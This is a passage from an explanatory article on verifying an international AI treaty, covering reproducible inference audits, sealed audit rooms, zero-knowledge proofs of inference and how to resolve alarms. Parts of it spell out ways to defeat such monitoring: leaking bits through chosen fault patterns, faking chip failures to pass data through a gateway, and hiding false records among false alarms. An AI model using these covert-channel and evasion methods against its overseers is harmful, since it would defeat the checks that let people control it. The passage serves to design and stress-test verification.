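Cankaya then showed that ordinary software is usually repeatable already if the host records the chip model, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be stored as one number. When these conditions were fixed, repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on chips at two cloud companies. Some models with compressed integer weights were exceptions because they used a routine in which many parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order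 they finish.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor. In one test, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values in part of a four-billion-weight language model. With such a program, each government could use its own processors for the duplicate computation and still get the same answer. Cankaya estimates that three large server processors have enough raw speed to recompute 3,200 average requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating another chip's rounding would take at least ten times as many, but 30 processors is still a small number for a data center.

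The list of five things may be too short for some number formats. Cankaya found that a reply depended on the number of other requests in its batch but never on their content. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tested software that converts text into lists of numbers for searching. It found that in one 8-bit format, the other inputs in the batch changed the results by up to 0.03. A host that used such a format would have to record whole batches.

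Rounding can also help the inspector. If a host secretly adds requests to a batch, the change in batch size may alter the rounding in the declared replies and reveal the extra requests. Software that produces the same output for any batch size would remove this evidence, so Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require software whose output varies with batch size. This would not always work, because the differences between batch sizes disappeared when the tested models read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

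These experiments covered only inference, which is their most serious limitation for a treaty on AI development. In training, some standard software for the backward pass adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Repeatable alternatives exist, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them, but nobody has yet shown the same bit-for-bit prediction for training. The gateway also fits inference better. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so the inspector would have to put the whole training cluster behind one gateway or tap the much faster cables inside it.

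### How a device can leak by failing

Because the computers in the sealed room must agree before anything leaves, any one of them can block a result by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The inspector's computer reads the host's data in plain text, so it could leak information about that data through deliberate faults. Cankaya counts each fault as one bit and suggests a fault budget, the number of faults the two sides agree to tolerate before becoming suspicious.

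One bit per fault is too low if the inspector can see which audits failed. Suppose the device causes ten faults in 1,000 audits. It can choose those ten in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, so the pattern can carry:

log₂(2.6 × 10²³) ≈ 78 bits

That is almost eight bits per fault. At a fault rate of 1%, four rounds of 1,000 audits could leak a 256-bit encryption key. Even one fault in 1,000 audits can convey about ten bits. Cankaya warns that leaks of fewer than ten bits from this room could be consequential, so a budget of ten faults would be far too large.

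The best remedy is probably to hide which audits failed. The room could complete all 1,000 audits and report only the number of faults. A count from zero to ten has 11 possible values, so it reveals less than 3.5 bits. Because the inspector would not know which record caused a problem, the room should rerun every failed audit on spare equipment before reporting the count. A random error, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, would probably disappear, while a false record would fail again.

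A fault budget also helps a dishonest host. The host could program its computer to disagree whenever the others found a violation, so that the violation would count as a fault. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 audits will find about three of them. A budget of 1% allows 30 faults, so the host could pass off all three as malfunctions. The two sides therefore need to resolve every fault, even when the total is within budget.

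The host can also fake failures in its AI chips to get information past the gateway. The gateway's designers expect about 96 genuine hardware failures a day at a site with 200,000 chips. If each one interrupts a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, each stopping point can encode 13 bits, for a total of about one kilobit a day. Counting the choice of which replies to interrupt would raise this estimate to about four kilobits a day. That is far too little to export a model, but it might be enough to report the result of a hidden experiment.

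### Zero-knowledge proofs instead of a sealed room

Cryptography might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host would show that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output without revealing the model's weights. The host would produce the proof on its own computer, so no device from the inspector would handle the host's unencrypted data, and the inspector would use its own computer to check the proof and reject false ones. This suits rivals well because neither has to trust the other's equipment.

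The main obstacle has been the time and hardware needed to produce the proofs. Checking them takes little computation (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Even a system this slow is useful if it only has to prove a random sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could prove about 11,000 such requests a day. If every proof was valid, the inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the site's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger might need ten times as many chips, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did for zkLLM.

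Two systems released in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and the company suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reported that proving takes 70–95 times as much work as running the model. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a competing system and compared it with FlashProve.

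| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 32 billion weights | 400 billion weights, about 16 billion of them used per token |
| Length of text | 4,096 tokens in the main test | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time on one chip | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 |
| Cost relative to inference | 41–50 times | 70–95 times |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | Every token of the reply | By default, only the next token |
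| How often the provable version prefers a different token from the original model | 13.7% | 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text |

At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request, 3,000 audits a day would cost less than $200. But Sable is unsuitable for secret models. Solberg estimates that Sable's proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, which would take less than a week at that rate. FlashProve protects the weights, but it does not check the random choices chatbots normally make, and a reply that the host had cut short would still pass as complete.

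Both systems prove the computation of a modified model that uses only whole numbers, which is why its preferred tokens differ from the original's. If the host served the ordinary version, a proof about the modified one does not show where a customer's reply came from. To close this gap, the host would have to switch all its customers to the provable version, or someone would have to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside the proof, which Cankaya describes as an open problem. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tackles the harder task of proving replies from unmodified commercial software. One such proof took 450 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

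Cankaya notes that zero-knowledge proof systems such as zkLLM hide a model's weights but require its architecture to be public. The architecture is one of the secrets that led hosts to reject raw power recordings. Proofs of training are also less developed than proofs of inference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove language-model training by adding up measurements of separate operations, each run on one short piece of text at a time, rather than by proving a complete training run.

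Proofs could therefore replace some audits of inference sooner than the sealed-room design assumes, particularly if the host is willing to serve a slightly less accurate model. Like sampling, however, proofs would not reveal work that the host kept out of the record, since it would never offer a proof for that work.

### What it would cost compared with a simple sensor

A power meter that reports when a building exceeds a fixed limit could run on a processor from the 1970s. Duplicate computation can be used to answer much more detailed questions, but it takes far more work.

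| | Power meter with a fixed limit | Gateway and sealed room |
|---|---|---|
| What it can check | Total energy use | Which model produced a sampled reply, and whether the rules allowed it |
| What both sides must inspect | The probe, the processor and its code | Splitters, one-way links and shielding |
| Records to keep | A running total | Up to 1,260 petabytes a year for 100,000 chips |
| What needs guarding | The meter and the power cables | Every cable and possible radio signal, the gateway and the room |
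| Work that leaves no record | Adds to the total, but the host may disguise it | Needs a separate check |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that the hard drives needed for storage would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. This estimate is based on the host wrapping every token in 200 bytes of formatting and storing all of it, so better data management could reduce the cost many times over. But the estimate covers only one copy, and a host that automatically fails an audit when a record is missing would want at least two. The host would also have to keep a year of customers' conversations, including ones it might otherwise delete, and protect them from theft.

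Guarding the inspector's computer is a harder problem because it sits in the host's building. The host could try to replace it, and the host also has to contain a foreign computer that can read its most valuable data. Cankaya thinks the sealed room could be as small as three server racks, which is much easier to protect than a whole data center. But a large host might need a room at every site, and secrets could escape from each one. The alternative is to send encrypted records to a few shared rooms, but then the data would leave the building.

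The main AI halls need protection against leaks in the other direction, because a host might use radio signals or the power lines to get results past the gateway. Cankaya thinks filters, shielding and deliberate radio noise could realistically keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to send, but a short message would take only seconds.

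Nobody has yet built the gateway. Its designers simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single typical cable at the edge of a data center. Other researchers have used a programmable switch to remove hidden messages from network traffic at full speed, but Cankaya wants a simpler circuit without software that an attacker could change, and no such circuit exists. Engineers at Amodo are still testing whether splitters work reliably on the fastest cables inside a data center, where dividing the light may leave too weak a signal. It is also unclear how to power the sealed room without letting information travel along the power cable.

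A first demonstration should be fairly cheap. The gateway's designers expect it to take a small team of engineers a few months, using one AI server, one gateway and one audit server. That would test whether the parts work together, but a government planning to cheat could build its own copy and practice against it for years. After the demonstration, skilled attackers would therefore need to spend a long time trying to defeat every part of the system, from the splitters to the guards' procedures.

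## Responding when the device reports a violation

When a verdict-only sensor reports a violation, the inspector learns that something is wrong but not what. The host may answer that the verdict is wrong, and if the device has discarded its measurements, neither side can check.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains in its safeguards glossary that a suspicious seal or camera recording does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed nuclear material. Inspectors can usually settle the matter by measuring the material again, but a finished computation leaves nothing to measure unless someone kept a record of it.

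Warhead inspections behind an information barrier are closer to the AI problem, but they have no settled way to respond to a reported violation either. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, a presentation for a US-China workshop, listed among the method's challenges how the two sides would resolve a false negative, in which a genuine warhead fails to match its template. Tewell added that finding out how strict the comparison can be takes many matching and non-matching items. These are easier to arrange for AI workloads than for warheads.

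### Possible causes of an alarm

When the device reports a mismatch, the cause could be cheating, a random hardware error, software that misclassified an unusual case, or sabotage of the device by the inspector's side. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Cheating by the host | A sensor that measures something else also raises an alarm; records are missing or altered |
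| Faulty AI hardware | The problem follows one machine and disappears when another machine repeats the work |
| Faulty sensor | The sensor gives the wrong answer to a known test signal |
| Unusual but permitted work | The alarm returns whenever the host openly runs the same program |
| Sabotage by the inspector's side | An identical device that the host trusts gives a different verdict on the same data |

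None of this evidence is conclusive. A host that stops a forbidden run as soon as the alarm sounds will look the same afterwards as one whose hardware had a temporary fault. Sabotage is also a serious possibility, because the inspector has a motive to cause a false alarm if an alarm can give it access to information that the sensor was meant to protect.

### A worked example

Suppose the sealed room at a data center reruns 1,000 recorded computations a day, and an honest record wrongly fails to match once in 10,000 times. (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites an experiment on language-model outputs that used this false-alarm rate.) Then:

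1,000 × 365 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 37 false alarms a year

If a second, independent check wrongly confirms 1% of those:

37 × 0.01 ≈ 0.37 confirmed false alarms a year, or about one every three years

The IAEA generally accepts a false-alarm probability of around 1% when it tests whether nuclear material is missing. At that rate, the first check here would raise ten false alarms a day, so frequent automated audits need a much stricter standard.

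The second calculation works only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. Random memory errors would meet that condition, but they are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one that found at most about 1 error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found at most about 30. Even at the higher rate, 100,000 devices would have about 26 errors a year, so a small random audit would almost never select an affected record.

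Most false mismatches would therefore probably come from software or record-keeping, for example when the host logs the wrong software version. A second check that uses the same log will repeat the mistake. If 10% of the false alarms have a shared cause of this kind, the second check will confirm all of those and 1% of the rest:

37 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 4 confirmed false alarms a year

That is eleven times as many false alarms as before, and they may arrive together. If a faulty update spoiled the records of 5% of one day's computations, the audit would raise about 50 false alarms that day, more than it normally raises in a year.

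The IAEA distinguishes random error, which shrinks when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic error, which does not. To reduce systematic error, a second check should use different software and, if possible, a different signal.

### Hiding among false alarms

A host that knows the normal false-alarm rate can try to cheat so little that any real alarms pass for false ones. The equivalent in nuclear safeguards is "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). When a plant processes nuclear material in bulk, its measured inventory never exactly matches its records, so a state could remove a little material and pass the loss off as measurement error. According to the IAEA, this is hardest to detect where measurements are poor or the plant handles very large quantities.

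A host could hide little training from the random audits in the example. False alarms average 37 a year and typically vary by about six by chance, so a host's false records might cause another dozen mismatches without attracting attention. Twelve extra mismatches in 365,000 audits correspond to about one false record in 30,000. At the 100,000-chip site from earlier sections, that would hide about 4 × 10²² FLOP a year, far below the ceiling of 10²⁶. Using false records to hide a run that reached the ceiling would cause roughly 29,000 mismatches.

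The same margin matters more if the treaty restricts how people may use a model. If the site answered 100 million requests a day, one false record in 30,000 would be enough to hide about 3,300 forbidden answers every day.

Compute totals are much easier to exploit. A constant error of 5% in the site's annual total is about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly two-thirds of the training ceiling. Classifiers also give a host more room to cheat than exact reruns do, because they raise many more false alarms. The IAEA looks for trends in unexplained differences over several years, and an AI inspector could do the same. A host that hid a little work every month would leave a growing surplus, while random errors would tend to cancel out.

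A host could also deliberately keep careless records, causing false alarms until inspectors stopped taking mismatches seriously. Cankaya assumes that a government will not cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. If the host can explain away half of all genuine alarms, its chance of getting caught falls by half.

But treating every alarm as a breach would be worse. The site in the example would cause a diplomatic crisis every ten days, and a country with 20 such sites would cause two a day. Cankaya expects an agreement run this way to collapse quickly, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

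### An escalation procedure

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps that reliably lead to a finding of either error or malice, but leaves the details open. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, from a request for clarification to a shutdown. A treaty could combine these ideas into five steps, to be followed until one settles the matter.

| Step | What more the inspector learns | Who could refuse |
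|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the measurement | Another verdict | Nobody, if the device does it automatically |
| 2. Use a second, independent sensor | A verdict based on a different signal | Nobody, if both sides installed it beforehand |
| 3. Open a sealed record on site | When the problem occurred and its probable cause | Either side, if opening it takes both sides' keys |
| 4. Interview staff | Who ordered the work and what it was for | The host, for staff with military secrets; any employee, for a particular question |
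| 5. Admit inspectors | The state of the equipment and, in extreme cases, the code | The host |

An audit is easy to repeat because the record still exists. A live sensor can only measure what the chips are doing now, so a clean second reading does not show that the host was compliant at the time of the first. After reporting a violation, the device should also test itself with a known signal.

The second sensor has the same limitation unless it was already running when the alarm occurred. The IAEA normally uses two surveillance or sealing measures at once where measuring the material again would be difficult, and an AI treaty could do the same. If the sensors disagreed, the alarm could still be correct, because a power meter might miss a small hidden job that an audit had detected.

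If the first three steps fail, Baker and colleagues suggest letting more people examine the host's declarations directly, starting with the host's most relevant employees. These employees can already see the secrets, so involving them discloses nothing new. Inspectors could interview them afterwards and temporarily draw more interviewees at random from the suspect site. The inspector's own staff might read the host's code only after that, since this would give up the confidentiality the sensor was built to preserve.

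A right to refuse access is useful to an honest host with unrelated military work in the building, but a dishonest host would use it too. The IAEA lists denial of access among its examples of possible anomalies, along with evidence of tampering. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could go further and make non-cooperation a violation in itself. A milder rule would let the host refuse one form of access if it offered another way to answer the same question.

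The inspector needs limits too, because each step discloses more than the last and a false alarm could start the process. The treaty could require confirmation from a device that the host trusts before step 3, and allow perhaps two openings of the sealed record per site per year. If confirmed false alarms occurred once every three years, an honest inspector would seldom reach that limit. If they occurred four times a year, the two sides would first need to fix whatever was causing false alarms in both devices.

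The procedure also has to be fast because the site in the example could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The first three steps should take days at most. Inspectors working under the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that gives them wider access, normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours for places on a site they are already visiting. A day's notice might give an operator enough time to delete a model, but hardly enough to remove thousands of chips.

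In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the inspector demand that some or all of the host's AI clusters shut down during the investigation. At the $2 per chip-hour they use in a separate cost estimate, switching off 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day. That is a reasonable price for stopping a dangerous training run, but an inspector could abuse the power by demanding a shutdown to slow a competitor. The treaty might therefore allow shutdowns only after a second sensor confirms the alarm, and require compensation if the alarm proves false.

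For cases that remain unresolved, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability. These would discourage a host from splitting one large violation into small, ambiguous ones.

### Keeping a sealed record

Step 3 requires the device to keep some of its data. It could encrypt its recordings, store them in the host's building and split the key between the two governments, so that neither could open them alone. The inspector would receive only a hash, and a missing or altered record would count against the host, as in the sealed-room audits.

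Keeping data exposes the host to leaks that a device storing only its verdicts would avoid. Baker and colleagues recommend encrypting sensitive evidence, storing it close to its owner and keeping it only briefly, perhaps for days if nothing looks wrong. But if the sensor reports once a month, a record deleted after a week will usually be gone before the inspector learns of the problem. The device should keep its data until the inspector has had time to challenge the latest verdict, and an alarm should stop any deletion.

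A building's power meter that takes two readings a second, at two bytes each, produces about 126 megabytes a year, which is trivial to store. A fast probe that takes ten million readings a second would produce 1.7 terabytes a day for every chip. It could continuously overwrite its memory and save only the readings from around the time of an alarm. Those readings would help to explain false alarms, but not to find violations that the classifier had missed.

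When the two sides open the record, the analysis can take place in the sealed room, and the inspector can receive a longer but still limited answer. An answer that identifies one of five causes and one hour in a 30-day month takes less than 12 bits. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could leak algorithms or small amounts of training data. For an audit of recorded traffic, Cankaya suggests releasing only the hashes of the suspicious records. Both sides could also reanalyze the sealed data when better software became available, so a cheating host would have to fool future software as well.

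### Reaching a conclusion about a state

Even a confirmed alarm may be weak evidence on its own. Suppose one host in a hundred starts cheating in a given year, carefully enough to cause only one confirmed alarm. With 0.37 confirmed false alarms per site per year, a confirmed alarm has only about a 3% chance of being genuine. One independent piece of evidence that is ten times likelier if the host is cheating would raise the chance to about 22%, and two such pieces would raise it to about 73%.

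The IAEA combines evidence in a broadly similar way, though not with a single formula. It compares what a state declares, what its own inspections and measurements find, and other information such as satellite images, trade records and reports from other governments. The first two supply the great majority of the evidence. A group of specialists looks for inconsistencies, internal committees review its findings, and the agency draws conclusions about each state once a year. The agency considers an anomaly at one plant as part of this process.

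In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) credits this cross-checking with making the IAEA work, and looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. Data centers could submit full lists of their hardware, much as nuclear plants list their material. A public database could collect research papers, company announcements and shipping information on AI hardware. Krawec considers the database highly feasible in the short term but the hardware lists much less so, because no international body has the power to demand them.

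An AI treaty would also need someone to weigh the evidence. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have its Executive Council help resolve disputes, an arrangement based partly on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The council could ask a technical body to gather documents and hold closed technical sessions. Possible outcomes include extra monitoring, restrictions on AI activities and the surrender of AI hardware. The draft acknowledges that the pace of AI development could make it hard to identify violations in time.

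A treaty between two rivals might have no such council. Baker and colleagues point to the permanent consultative commissions of earlier arms control agreements, where experts from both sides could deal with ambiguities promptly. Such a commission could resolve most faults and misunderstandings, but its members might split along national lines over a serious accusation. Each government would then have to decide for itself whether the other had cheated.
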